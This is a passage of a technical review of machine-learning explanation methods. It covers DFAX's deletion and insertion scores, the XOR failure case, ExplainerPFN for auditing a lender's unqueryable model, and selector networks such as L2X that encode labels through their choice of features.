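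Li and Ting used ten datasets of tables, text and images, with a different kind of classifier for most of them, from logistic regression to a deep image network. They explained 100 held-out inputs per dataset. To mask a feature they replaced its value with a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and they repeated the procedure 100 times. Besides the methods above, they included LINEX, a local-fit method designed to give stable explanations, and a random ranking. The averages over the ten datasets were:

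| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| LINEX | 0.529 | 0.633 |
| SLISE | 0.546 | 0.607 |
| MAPLE | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| Random ranking | 0.571 | 0.584 |

DFAX's lead varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, it had a deletion score of 0.161, against 0.459 for DLIME. On company bankruptcies, it scored 0.594, against 0.616 for the best competing method. On the diabetes data, DLIME did about as well as DFAX.

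A method that described the data but had nothing to do with the classifier could not beat a random ranking by this much, so these results are about the classifiers. How well they support DFAX as an account of what a classifier relies on depends on what raises the two scores.

### Random noise as a mask

On the film-review dataset, random masking can give the classifier inputs that no real review could produce. The features are weights for 300 words, and most words are absent from most reviews. Suppose a word occurs in 5% of reviews, always with the same weight. After rescaling, its absence corresponds to −0.23 and its presence to 4.36. A draw from a standard normal distribution almost never comes near 4.36, and about four times in ten it falls below −0.23, which would mean that the word appears fewer than zero times.

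Li and Ting anticipate this complaint and reply that their definition governs how a method builds explanations, whereas the masking happens afterwards and changes only the test inputs. This fairly answers the charge that DFAX breaks its own rule. But they justified the rule by arguing that a classifier's behaviour on impossible records has no bearing on how it works in normal use, and if so, that behaviour is also a poor standard for judging explanations. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, raise this objection against both scores in general. They add that a mask can itself be evidence. For example, when a classifier separates black cats from white cats, blacking out part of the picture may make "black cat" more probable. Instead of masking, they fill the removed parts with realistic content from an image generator, which they steer away from adding new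 evidence for the predicted class.

Which method scores best can also depend on the kind of mask. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on the same image network and found that the order changed considerably with the mask. They show that this happens even with a linear model, whose output is a sum of feature values times weights. Replacing a value with zero removes the product of weight and value, so the best ranking orders features by that product. Adding random positive noise to the value changes the output by the weight times the noise, so the best ranking orders features by weight alone. Insertion gave steadier rankings in their tests, but 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the network's training data.

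SHAP's position in the table is another reason for caution. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proved that for logistic regression and naive Bayes, ordering features by Shapley value gives the best possible insertion score. The proof assumes that masking sets each feature to a fixed reference value, and that the Shapley values use the same reference. Yet in Li and Ting's experiments, SHAP did worse on insertion than a random ranking for logistic regression on the Rice dataset (0.726 against 0.739), and much worse for naive Bayes on the film reviews (0.624 against 0.767).

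The proof does not strictly apply, because the masks were random and SHAP averaged over 100 background records. But Li and Ting's explanation, that synthetic records hurt SHAP's performance, is hard to accept for the logistic regression, which applies the same weights to every record, possible or impossible. Perhaps SHAP and the test replaced values differently. A version of SHAP did best overall when Hama and colleagues compared six methods on housing prices and particle-physics data, so DFAX's lead over SHAP is weaker evidence than its lead over DLIME or a random ranking.

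### Choosing settings by the same scores

Li and Ting chose each method's settings by the average of its deletion and insertion performance on 100 validation inputs from the training set. This is ordinary practice in machine learning, and the test inputs were separate, so DFAX was not tuned on them. DFAX also did not have an unusual amount to tune. It had one setting, $\gamma$, with nine candidate values, while LINEX had six settings. SHAP and MAPLE had only a choice between two ways of selecting background records.

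Selecting the explanation that does best under random masking is a problem because the choice of $\gamma$ changes what "typical" means. For the diabetes data, the best value was 10,000, which gives almost no weight to a stored value a tenth of a standard deviation away. For the film reviews, it was 0.001, which still gives a weight of 0.90 to a value ten standard deviations away. With a kernel this wide, the score mostly compares the value's average squared distance from the two groups rather than estimating a density.

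Tuning $\gamma$ this way requires querying the classifier, because both scores require running it on masked inputs. A user who cannot query it can still compute DFAX but would have to choose $\gamma$ another way, and the published averages do not show how well DFAX would then perform.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, go much further and train a network to produce explanations that directly optimise the area under these curves. They also evaluate the explanations on measures the network was not trained to optimise, including a test of whether randomising the model's parameters changes the explanations. DFAX would benefit from such checks, because measures of faithfulness often disagree.

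### Film reviews and breast tumours

Li and Ting also list the word that DFAX and DLIME each ranked as most important in short reviews from the film website Rotten Tomatoes. DFAX's words included "compelling", "fascinating" and "moving" in positive reviews, and "bad", "dull" and "too" in negative ones. DLIME's top word was "real" in a review where DFAX's was "compelling", and "humor" in one where DFAX's was "bad". Li and Ting regard DFAX's words as more reasonable, and most readers would agree, but this is a judgement of plausibility. The classifier was right about only 76% of reviews, and it might well have given weight to "humor".

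A better argument for DFAX in this case is that it computes something close to what naive Bayes computes. Naive Bayes classifies a review by working out, for each word separately, how probable the word's value is in positive and negative reviews, and then combining the results. Unlike DFAX, it learns its probabilities from labels and compares them as ratios instead of differences. A method that scores features one at a time should do well on a classifier that combines them one at a time, and DFAX's insertion score here was 0.991. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of how well DFAX explains classifiers that use words in combination.

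In the tumour test, Li and Ting used measurements of 314 genes in each of 527 cells from HER2-positive breast tumours. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, predicted each cell's tissue type. For each cell, they kept the 157 genes with the highest scores, replaced the other 157 with random values, and ran the forest again. The predictions stayed the same for 95.64% of cells with DFAX's genes and 79.51% with DLIME's, so about 23 cells changed class with DFAX and 108 with DLIME. Of the cancer cells, 6 changed with DFAX and 44 with DLIME.

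The retained half must contain much of what the forest uses, because genes it ignores could not preserve a prediction. But the 157 retained genes could also include many that merely correlate with the ones that matter. The selection also favours the prediction, since DFAX keeps the values most typical of the predicted class and discards those that point to another tissue type. A biologist could conclude from this test that the retained measurements are usually enough for the forest to reach the same answer, but not that the retained genes are the ones the forest depends on.

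### Exactly one of two bits

Scoring features one at a time fails completely for some simple classifiers. Suppose an input consists of two bits that are independent and fair, meaning that each is on half the time. The classifier answers "yes" if exactly one bit is on. The "yes" inputs are then 10 and 01, and the "no" inputs are 00 and 11. The first bit is on in half of the "yes" inputs and in half of the "no" inputs. Its value is equally typical of both classes, so its DFAX score is

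$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0,$$

and the same holds for the second bit. A different $\gamma$ would not help, because the two distributions are identical. Yet changing either bit always changes the answer. The Shapley value of each bit is 0.25 for a "yes" input, since revealing one bit leaves the expected output at 0.5 and revealing the other then raises it to 1.

This function, known as XOR, is a standard hard case for measures of importance. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) assigns each feature half of the true importance because both are necessary for the prediction. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), the built-in importance measure of XGBoost, a popular program based on decision trees, gave all the importance to one feature. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) attributes the problem to the function itself, since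 it arises without any correlation between the features. SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* similarly warns about selecting variables one at a time, because a variable whose distributions in two classes overlap completely can still be useful together with another.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022) suggests that true XOR patterns are uncommon in real datasets, citing the practical success of feature-selection methods that assume there are none. DFAX's results also suggest this, because deletion and insertion would expose the failure if it were common. Suppose a classifier uses two of ten fair bits in the XOR pattern. DFAX gives all ten a score of zero, so its ranking is no better than random. If masking replaces a bit with a fair random one, the expected deletion score is about 0.63 for a random ranking and 0.50 for a ranking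 that puts the two relevant bits first. The corresponding insertion scores are 0.68 and 0.95. DFAX beat the random ranking on all ten datasets, so in each of them single features must carry a fair amount of the evidence that affects the classifier's output.

Some natural tasks do have this form, though. A detector might flag essays as patched together if exactly one half uses British spelling. Most essays are consistent, so the two features, the spelling of each half, are far from independent. But if British and American spelling are equally common in each half, among both flagged and unflagged essays, each feature still scores zero. The detector responds only to a mismatch between the halves, which a score for one half can't show.

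Li and Ting plan to extend DFAX to groups of features. Scoring the two bits as a pair would solve the problem here, because the combination 10 makes up half of the "yes" inputs and none of the "no" inputs. However, the 300 words in the film-review data form 44,850 pairs, and estimating the joint density of several features takes more data than estimating the density of one.

### Labels in place of predictions

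Li and Ting mention as an advantage that DFAX can use the true labels instead of the predictions. It then explains what distinguishes the classes in the data, with no classifier involved. If the classifier is accurate, this substitution barely changes the scores. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 machine-written and 1,000 human-written texts, and a detector gets 99% of each group right. It then flags 990 machine-written texts and 10 human-written ones. Both densities in the formula are averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so exchanging 10 of the 1,000 texts in each group changes each density by at most 0.01. A feature's score, which ranges from −1 to 1, therefore changes by at most 0.02.

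For any other detector with the same accuracy on these texts, the scores are also within 0.02 of those computed from the labels, so the scores for two such detectors can differ by at most 0.04 when both flag the same text. Even if one relied on vocabulary and the other on punctuation, DFAX would explain them in almost the same way, as conditional Shapley values do for accurate classifiers. The bound is looser when one class is rare. If only 20 of the 2,000 texts were machine-written, a few errors could noticeably change the group of flagged texts.

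The relevant accuracy is that on the stored collection, which was the training set in Li and Ting's experiments. Classifiers usually do better on their training data than on new data, and a random forest often fits its training data almost perfectly. The forest in the tumour test classified about 73% of held-out cells correctly, but its predictions for the training cells may have been nearly identical to the labels. If so, DFAX learned which genes mark each tissue type, and the classifier contributed little beyond the predicted class of the cell being explained.

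Storing predictions for inputs outside the training set would make the explanation depend more on the classifier, because the record would then include its mistakes. A user with labels for those inputs could run DFAX once with the predictions and once with the labels, and look for features whose scores differ. Those differences would come from inputs the classifier got wrong. They would still be associations, but with the classifier's behavior rather than with the labels alone.

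## Explaining a model that cannot be queried

Suppose a lender's proprietary model gives an applicant a low score and the lender refuses her a loan. She wants to know which entries on her form counted against her, especially whether her sex did. The lender will not run the model for her or for an outside auditor, but the auditor has a table of past applications with the model's score for each. A table showing only approvals and refusals would be less useful, because two refused applicants may have had very different scores.

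In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) worked with tables like this, including one from LendingClub. They trained one readable model to imitate the recorded scores and another to predict the outcomes, such as who repaid, and looked for differences between the two. They also devised a statistical test for whether a table lacks features that the original model used. It indicated that ProPublica's published data on COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, probably lack at least one such feature. The lender's model may also use a feature that is missing from the auditor's table, in which case any explanation learned from the table will attribute that feature's effect to recorded features correlated with it.

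### How ExplainerPFN works

In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to recover Shapley values from a model's inputs and scores alone. True explanations are unavailable for models that cannot be queried, so to train their program they generated hundreds of thousands of artificial tables, trained a model on each, and computed the explanations themselves.

Each table starts with a random causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Random noise enters the graph, and each arrow applies a function, such as a sine, a square or a step, to the value it passes on. Each pass through the graph produces one row of the table. Some variables become the features, one becomes a yes-or-no label, and the rest are discarded. A feature may have no connection to the label, as in real tables.

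Fonseca and Stoyanovich then train a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict the label. They compute its Shapley values for every row, using exact computation when there are few features and sampling when there are many. Finally, they train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the Shapley values from the features and the small network's predictions.

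The transformer is based on TabPFN, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables that makes predictions for a new table by taking the whole table as input, with no further training. ExplainerPFN also takes the lender's whole table as input, without further training. For each feature of each application, it divides the possible Shapley values into narrow ranges and gives each range a probability. It reports the mean of this distribution as the score. It was trained to give a high probability to the range that contains the true Shapley value.

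### Three corrections

Unlike true Shapley values, the transformer's estimates are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore adjust them in three steps that use only the estimates and the recorded scores.

The first step subtracts the average of all the estimates in the table, because true Shapley values average zero over the population used to compute them. The second multiplies every estimate by the same number, so that their standard deviation equals the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of features. This scaling would be right if the Shapley values of different features varied independently, which is doubtful for features such as income and education. It also cannot correct estimates that are too large for one feature relative to another, because it scales all features equally.

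The third step makes each applicant's estimates add up to her score. If her score is $\hat y_i$, the average score is $v$ and her estimates after the first two steps are $\phi_i^j$, every feature receives the same extra amount:

$$\epsilon_i=\frac{\hat y_i-v-\sum_{j=1}^m\phi_i^j}{m}.$$

Suppose the applicant's score is 0.2, the average is 0.6, and her four estimates add up to −0.2. They should add up to −0.4, so the correction adds −0.05 to each. If the estimate for sex was correctly zero, the corrected explanation wrongly shows sex counting against her.

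On synthetic tables, the three steps together brought the estimates closer to the true Shapley values on average, but the third step alone made them worse. The estimate for the one feature the auditor is asking about could still have an error of this kind, even though the average improved.

### An average over possible lenders

Many different models could have produced the lender's table, and they can have different Shapley values. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this and describe ExplainerPFN's output as a posterior mean attribution. This is an average over the models that could lie behind the table, weighted by how likely the training procedure makes each of them:

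$$\hat\phi_j(x)\approx\sum_f p(f\mid X,\hat Y)\,\phi_j(x;f).$$

Here $X$ and $\hat Y$ are the recorded inputs and scores, $f$ is a possible model, and $\phi_j(x;f)$ is the Shapley value of feature $j$ under that model. The probabilities come from the random graphs and small networks used in training, not from any knowledge of how lenders build models.

An average of this kind can be wrong about every model that went into it. Suppose half the applicants in a table are women, and all the women and none of the men work part-time. One possible lender deducts 30 points for being a woman and ignores working hours. Another deducts 60 points for part-time work but adds 30 for being a woman. Both give every woman in the table 30 points less than an otherwise identical man, so their recorded scores are the same. If the two lenders are equally likely, the interventional Shapley values for a woman are:

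| | First lender | Second lender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −15 | +15 | 0 |
| Part-time work | 0 | −30 | −15 |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The average gives sex a score of zero, although both lenders use it. The average would correctly describe a third lender who deducts 30 points for part-time work and ignores sex, but the example has no such lender. The scores still add up to the correct total, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

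ExplainerPFN computes a distribution and then takes its mean. In this example, an ideal distribution for sex would have one peak at −15 and another at +15, and an auditor who saw both would know that the table does not determine which value is right. Reporting the distribution would therefore be better than reporting only the mean, although its shape would still depend on which models the training procedure tends to produce.

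Fonseca and Stoyanovich call the result "true to the data", which is Chen and colleagues' label for conditional Shapley values, and *ExplainerPFN* does give the conditional formula. But the reference values in the paper's case study came from SHAP with the training data as background, which appears to be the interventional calculation. If so, ExplainerPFN estimates what a typical model would use, given the table.

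They also state that every other way of computing Shapley values, conditional ones included, requires access to the model, which seems too strong. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, estimate the expected output for a set of revealed features by training a regression to predict the model's output from those features alone. They had access to the models, but the regressions need only the outputs for recorded inputs. Seven features require 126 regressions, one for each subset except the empty and full sets, and TabPFN took about half a minute on a table of that size. The auditor could do the same with the lender's scores, without averaging over imaginary lenders. The resulting values would still attribute to sex whatever it reveals about part-time work, so they would not show whether the model uses sex either.

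### Tests on eleven datasets

Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 public datasets it had not been trained on, each with 61 to 5,789 rows and 4 to 10 features. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a small neural network, computed both models' SHAP values, and measured how well ExplainerPFN's scores correlated with them. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

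Fonseca and Stoyanovich found no other method that worked without access to the model, so they compared ExplainerPFN with few-shot surrogate explainers. A surrogate receives the true SHAP values for 2 to 10 rows and learns to predict the rest. An auditor might have these values if the lender had released a few explanations or allowed a few queries. They used TabPFN, a random forest and a neural network as surrogates. The table below gives the results for ExplainerPFN and the TabPFN surrogate, averaged over the 11 datasets and for German Credit, the only dataset about loans. The column headings name the classifier being explained.

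| | Average, forest | Average, network | German Credit, forest | German Credit, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerPFN, no examples | 0.439 | 0.395 | 0.160 | 0.213 |
| TabPFN, 2 examples | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.049 |
| TabPFN, 4 examples | 0.383 | 0.335 | 0.156 | 0.282 |
| TabPFN, 6 examples | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.133 | 0.258 |
| TabPFN, 8 examples | 0.470 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 0.366 |
| TabPFN, 10 examples | 0.546 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.445 |

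On average, ExplainerPFN did about as well as a surrogate with four to six true explanations, even though it had none. Its results varied widely between datasets. For the forest, the correlation was 0.897 on measurements of genuine and forged banknotes but 0.098 on data about national flags.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich's results do not support their claim that two reference explanations can be enough for high fidelity. With two examples, the best correlation that any of the three surrogates reached on any dataset was 0.413, and many correlations were close to zero. Four examples sometimes helped a great deal, as on a set of 61 echocardiograms, where TabPFN's correlation for the forest rose from 0.190 to 0.845.

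ExplainerPFN did badly on German Credit, the dataset closest to the applicant's case. Fonseca and Stoyanovich also compared the most important third of the features according to ExplainerPFN, rounded down, with the most important third according to SHAP. German Credit has seven features, so each method contributes a pair. The score is the number of features the pairs share divided by the number of distinct features they contain. Identical pairs score 1, pairs with one feature in common score 1/3, and pairs with none score 0. A pair chosen at random would score 0.206 on average. ExplainerPFN scored 0.118 for the forest and 0.170 for the network, so it was no better than guessing at picking out the two most important features.

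The method performed worse on tables with more features, and the correlation averaged only 0.13 on synthetic tables with 50 features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend it for tables with up to about eight features whose correlations are not extreme, and suggest treating the scores for other tables as rough indications of direction. German Credit is within these limits because its features are only weakly correlated on average, so an auditor who followed this advice could still get a poor explanation. According to Fonseca and Stoyanovich, one likely cause of such failures is that the features in real tables are more skewed and more strongly correlated than those in the synthetic ones.

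Their case study directly concerns a protected attribute, sex. They trained a network on 2,000 census records from Alabama to predict public health insurance coverage from age, education, income and sex. ExplainerPFN's scores had an overall correlation of 0.32 with SHAP's. The two methods agreed well on education and income but less well on sex. The researchers then chose one person to illustrate agreement and another to illustrate disagreement. Both methods gave sex a large negative score for the first, a 19-year-old. For the second, a 35-year-old, SHAP gave sex a strongly positive score and ExplainerPFN a strongly negative one. Because they chose the second person for the disagreement, the case doesn't show how common such reversals are, but an applicant who received only ExplainerPFN's scores could not tell whether her case was one of them.

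### What the table shows about one lender

A large negative score for sex would be a reason to investigate the lender, because it means that sex usually lowered the output for people like the applicant in the artificial networks whose tables resembled this one. A score near zero would not rule out that the lender's model uses sex, because the average can be zero even when every plausible model uses it. ExplainerPFN is also likely to be least reliable for the lenders an auditor most wants to catch. If a lender's model is unusual in a way that barely affects the recorded scores, the estimate will be close to what is normal for such tables. The tests do not cover this case, because their classifiers were trained in the ordinary way and none was built to use a protected attribute covertly.

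Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend ExplainerPFN mainly for triage, and warn that people could misuse approximate scores as evidence of compliance or fairness.

The table can sometimes provide better evidence. Suppose two applicants have identical entries except for sex, and their scores differ. If the table contains everything the model uses, and the model always gives the same score to the same entries, then it must use sex. This inference doesn't require averaging over possible models. But exact matches on the other features become rare as the number of features grows, and the part-time example has none. The table may also omit something the model uses, as Tan and colleagues suspected for COMPAS. The two applicants might then differ in something the lender knew but the table doesn't include.

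True Shapley values for two applicants would add similar evidence. Two applicants are far too few to train a surrogate, but if the values are interventional, a non-zero value for sex for either applicant would show that the model uses sex. Two zeros would show much less, because the model might use sex only for other applicants. The auditor would also have to trust the lender to have computed the values honestly.

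### What a few queries would add

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the particular system they are auditing. The auditor can resubmit the applicant's application with only the entry for sex changed, and if the score changes, the model uses sex. One query could therefore be enough, whereas computing her Shapley values exactly, with seven features and 100 background records, could take almost 12,800.

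If her score stays the same, sex made no direct difference to it, but the model might still use sex for others. Suppose changing the entry would alter the score of 5% of applicants. The auditor already has the original scores, so testing 60 randomly chosen applicants takes 60 queries, provided the lender has not updated the model since. The probability of finding at least one affected applicant is

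$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95.$$

A test of this size would probably miss an effect limited to one applicant in a thousand. After finding a first case, the auditor could look for the effect among similar applications, which is impossible with a fixed table.

Changing the entry for sex does not reveal whether the model uses part-time work in its place. The auditor can also vary working hours, but only after suspecting that they matter, and cannot learn from queries why the lender included them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue for access to a system's internals and to information about its development, such as code, documentation and training data. The documentation for the lender's model could show whether it has an entry for sex. If it has none, the auditor has no such entry to change and is left to investigate how the other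 entries stand in for sex.

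## Networks trained to pick out the important features

An exact explanation of one loan decision can take thousands of queries, and larger inputs need more. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP needs about 27 seconds for a single image of 32 by 32 pixels. On census records with 13 features, SHAP took about a second per record. CoRTX is a network that learns from a whole collection of inputs to output importance scores directly, so it needs only one pass for each new input. It took 0.00015 seconds per record, but its error was more than three times as large.

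Some of these networks, called selectors, choose a few features instead of scoring them all. Selectors are difficult to train because nobody has a list of the right features for them to learn from.

### A selector and a predictor

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) solved this by adding a second network, the predictor. Their method, L2X, evaluates a selection by whether the predictor can recover the class from the selected features alone. To explain a classifier of film reviews, the selector takes a whole review as input and keeps ten words. L2X replaces the rest with zeros, and the predictor estimates the class from those ten. Training adjusts both networks together so that the predictor gives the right class a higher probability.

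L2X keeps the same number of features in every input. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) introduced, makes a separate yes-or-no choice for each feature, so the number can vary, and it charges a price for every feature it keeps. Both methods fit one objective:

$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x\odot s)-\lambda|s|\bigr].$$

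Here $s$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected features, $q_\beta$ is the selector, $p_\theta$ is the predictor, and $x\odot s$ is the input with the unselected features hidden. The penalty for each selected feature is $\lambda$. L2X limits $|s|$ instead of using this penalty.

The source of $y$ determines what the selector explains. If $y$ is the true label, no classifier is involved, and the selector learns which features are enough to recover the labels. In L2X, $y$ is the classifier's output, so the predictor learns to imitate the classifier from partial inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as implicitly training a surrogate.

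L2X learns only from recorded inputs and outputs, so if two words always occur together, which one the selector picks depends on chance during training.

L2X has an advantage over DFAX, which scores features one at a time. In one synthetic test in *Learning to Explain*, a continuous version of XOR, the class depended on the product of two features, neither of which was informative by itself. L2X was among the three methods that found the two features most reliably.

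The test on film reviews used a classifier with 90% accuracy. When Chen, Song and colleagues gave it only the ten selected words, with zeros in place of the rest, its prediction stayed the same for over 90% of reviews. They also asked people to guess the sentiment from the ten words. The guesses matched the classifier's prediction 84.4% of the time, not counting reviews that people judged neutral, compared with 83.3% for people who had the full review. The difference is small enough to be chance, but surprisingly, removing most of a review did not make the prediction harder to guess, possibly because the removed words included most of the evidence against it.

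### A digit in the position of one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, applied L2X to images of handwritten digits, with the true digit as the target, and let the selector keep only one pixel per image. The predictor named the right digit for 96.0% of the test images, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary classifier with access to every pixel.

The position of a single pixel can tell the predictor which of ten digits an image shows, even though the pixel's brightness cannot. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit as a 5 and then select a pixel whose position stands for 5. Because the two networks train together, the predictor learns which position stands for which digit. This is called encoding, because the selection conveys the class through which features are chosen instead of through their values.

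A choice among $N$ options can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and

$$\log_2 784\approx 9.6,\qquad \log_2 10\approx 3.3,$$

so the position of one pixel has room for almost three times the information needed to name a digit. In practice, L2X has somewhat less room. It hides a pixel by multiplying it by zero, and if black is stored as zero, a selected black pixel looks the same as a hidden one. The selector must then choose a pixel with ink on it, but ten distinguishable positions are enough.

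Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the best solution when the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature is penalized. The selector then keeps at most one feature. If the class is uncertain, different selections can encode different probabilities. There are 306,936 ways to select two pixels out of 784, enough to encode many levels of confidence. Replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions does not help, because an ordinary classifier's input always determines its prediction.

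The same could happen with text. The predictor in the film-review test averaged the selected words, so it could not use their positions, but a selector could still have kept "the" in positive reviews and "of" in negative ones. People could not have guessed the sentiment from such words, so L2X probably did not do this much.

The digit result shows what the objective rewards, but it may exaggerate how often L2X encodes at ordinary settings. Jethani and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the smallest one that left the predictor's accuracy within 5% of the full classifier's. This rule favours the version that encodes most successfully. Still, a user who wants short explanations and can judge only by the predictor's accuracy might well tune L2X the same way.

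### Features that decide which other features matter

Joint training can also produce a selection that contains real evidence but leaves out an important feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood value that indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

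The selector can read the troponin value and keep only the heart images. The predictor can then infer from this selection that troponin was abnormal. Including the value would not improve the prediction but would increase the penalty by $\lambda$, so the best solution leaves it out. A doctor who reads the explanation would not learn that troponin affected the prediction, although it did so for every patient.

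*Learning to Explain* included a test with a branching feature of this kind, and L2X did better on it than the competing methods. Each input had ten features, five of them relevant: one that determined the branch, and four that mattered on that branch. The measure was the median rank of the relevant features. A perfect method ranks them 1 to 5, for a median of 3. A method that ranks the branching feature last, at 10, and the other four 1 to 4 also has a median of 3, so the test could not detect that a method had missed the branching feature.

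### Training the predictor on random selections

Encoding works only if the predictor has learned the selector's code. Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning it by training on random selections. For each training input, they keep or hide each feature with equal probability, regardless of what the input contains. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information about the class, so the predictor can learn only from the values it sees. If training succeeds completely, the predictor's output for any set of features $S$ is $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the class given those values.

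EVAL-X tests any feature selection method by measuring how accurately a predictor trained on random subsets of the features recovers the class from the method's selections. REAL-X is an explanation method that trains a selector to find a small set of features that works well with this kind of predictor. The predictor never adapts to the selector.

The experiments on the digits included BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with joint training, to check whether other details of the training caused the improvement.

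| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. BASE-X had kept few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, which suggests encoding. INVASE's lower accuracy probably has a different cause. It kept much the same pixels for every digit, and a fixed selection cannot encode anything, so Jethani and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to poor training on inputs with many features.

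EVAL-X also has a weakness on images this large. If each of the 784 pixels has an even chance of being kept, the number kept is nearly always between 340 and 440. The predictor is therefore almost never trained on images with only one or twenty visible pixels, yet EVAL-X relies on its predictions for such images. On data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets and got results similar to EVAL-X's. That check is infeasible for 784 pixels. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no model could identify the digit from one pixel, but the other scores might be partly due to the inputs being unlike the training images.

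REAL-X also has an advantage because its selector trains against the same kind of predictor that EVAL-X uses, but its accuracy still fell from 93.8% to 86.7%. Perhaps its selector had learned to exploit errors in its own predictor that a newly trained one did not share.

On chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance because the two classes are nearly equal in size. REAL-X also did better on these X-rays, and two radiologists preferred its selections.

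Jethani and colleagues used three synthetic datasets with 11 features for the branching problem. The sign of the eleventh feature determined which of two formulas produced the label, and the formulas used different features.

| | Branching feature selected (datasets 1, 2, 3) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (datasets 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 68.4%, 70.1%, 76.9% |
| INVASE | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 66.8%, 69.2%, 78.8% |
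| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 68.6%, 71.2%, 79.3% |

REAL-X always kept the branching feature but selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. EVAL-X's accuracy scores hardly reflected these differences. L2X left out the branching feature in three quarters of the cases on the first dataset but scored only 0.2 points lower than REAL-X, so no one would have suspected the omission from the scores alone.

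In these experiments, EVAL-X's predictor learned from true labels. A good score therefore means the selected features carry information about the label, whether or not a given classifier uses them. When the classifier makes a mistake, a faithful explanation might score badly, because the features that led to the mistake are evidence for the wrong label.

One can train EVAL-X's predictor on a classifier's outputs instead of the data's labels. The test then applies to that classifier, but like conditional Shapley values, it treats features that carry the same information as interchangeable.

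### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed another test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in 2019 to deal with the unfamiliar inputs that masking creates in an ordinary deletion test. For each explanation method, ROAR masks the training and test inputs according to the explanations, trains a new model on the masked training inputs so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar, and measures the model's accuracy on the masked test inputs.

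For L2X's single pixels, the new model is trained on images with one visible pixel, each labelled with the correct digit. This is the same task L2X's predictor had, so the new model can learn the code in the same way. It should therefore reach about 96% accuracy, which would give the explanations an excellent score. If the test removes the selected features instead of keeping them, the positions of the gaps can carry the code. ROAR trains a new model to deal with unfamiliar inputs, but this exposes the test to encoding. Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to avoid both problems.

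Like Shapley regression values, ROAR scores come from retrained models, which may rely on evidence that the original classifier never used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) leaves ROAR out of its framework for comparing faithfulness tests because ROAR changes the model instead of measuring how a fixed model responds.

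*Learning to Explain* tests its selections by giving the selected words to the original classifier. That classifier never trained on the selections, so it is harder for the selecting network to pass the test by encoding the label in its choice of words. However, the test gives the classifier inputs unlike its training data, which is the problem ROAR was meant to avoid.

### Showing only the evidence for one class

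A selection of features can mislead even when every value in it is real evidence and the predictor has learned no code. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) attributes this to explaining one class at a time, as LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and many other methods do. These methods give high scores to features that support the class and low scores to those that count against it, so the class looks more probable than it is to a reader who sees only the top features. The paper calls this label leakage.

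Suppose half of the texts in a collection are machine-written, and words A and B each occur in 80% of the machine-written texts and 20% of the human ones, independently within each group. A text with both words is probably machine-written, and a text with neither is probably human. A text with only one of them has a 50% probability of being machine-written, because the presence of one word and the absence of the other cancel out. The best possible classifier labels 80% of all texts correctly, because it can only guess for the 32% that contain exactly one of the words.

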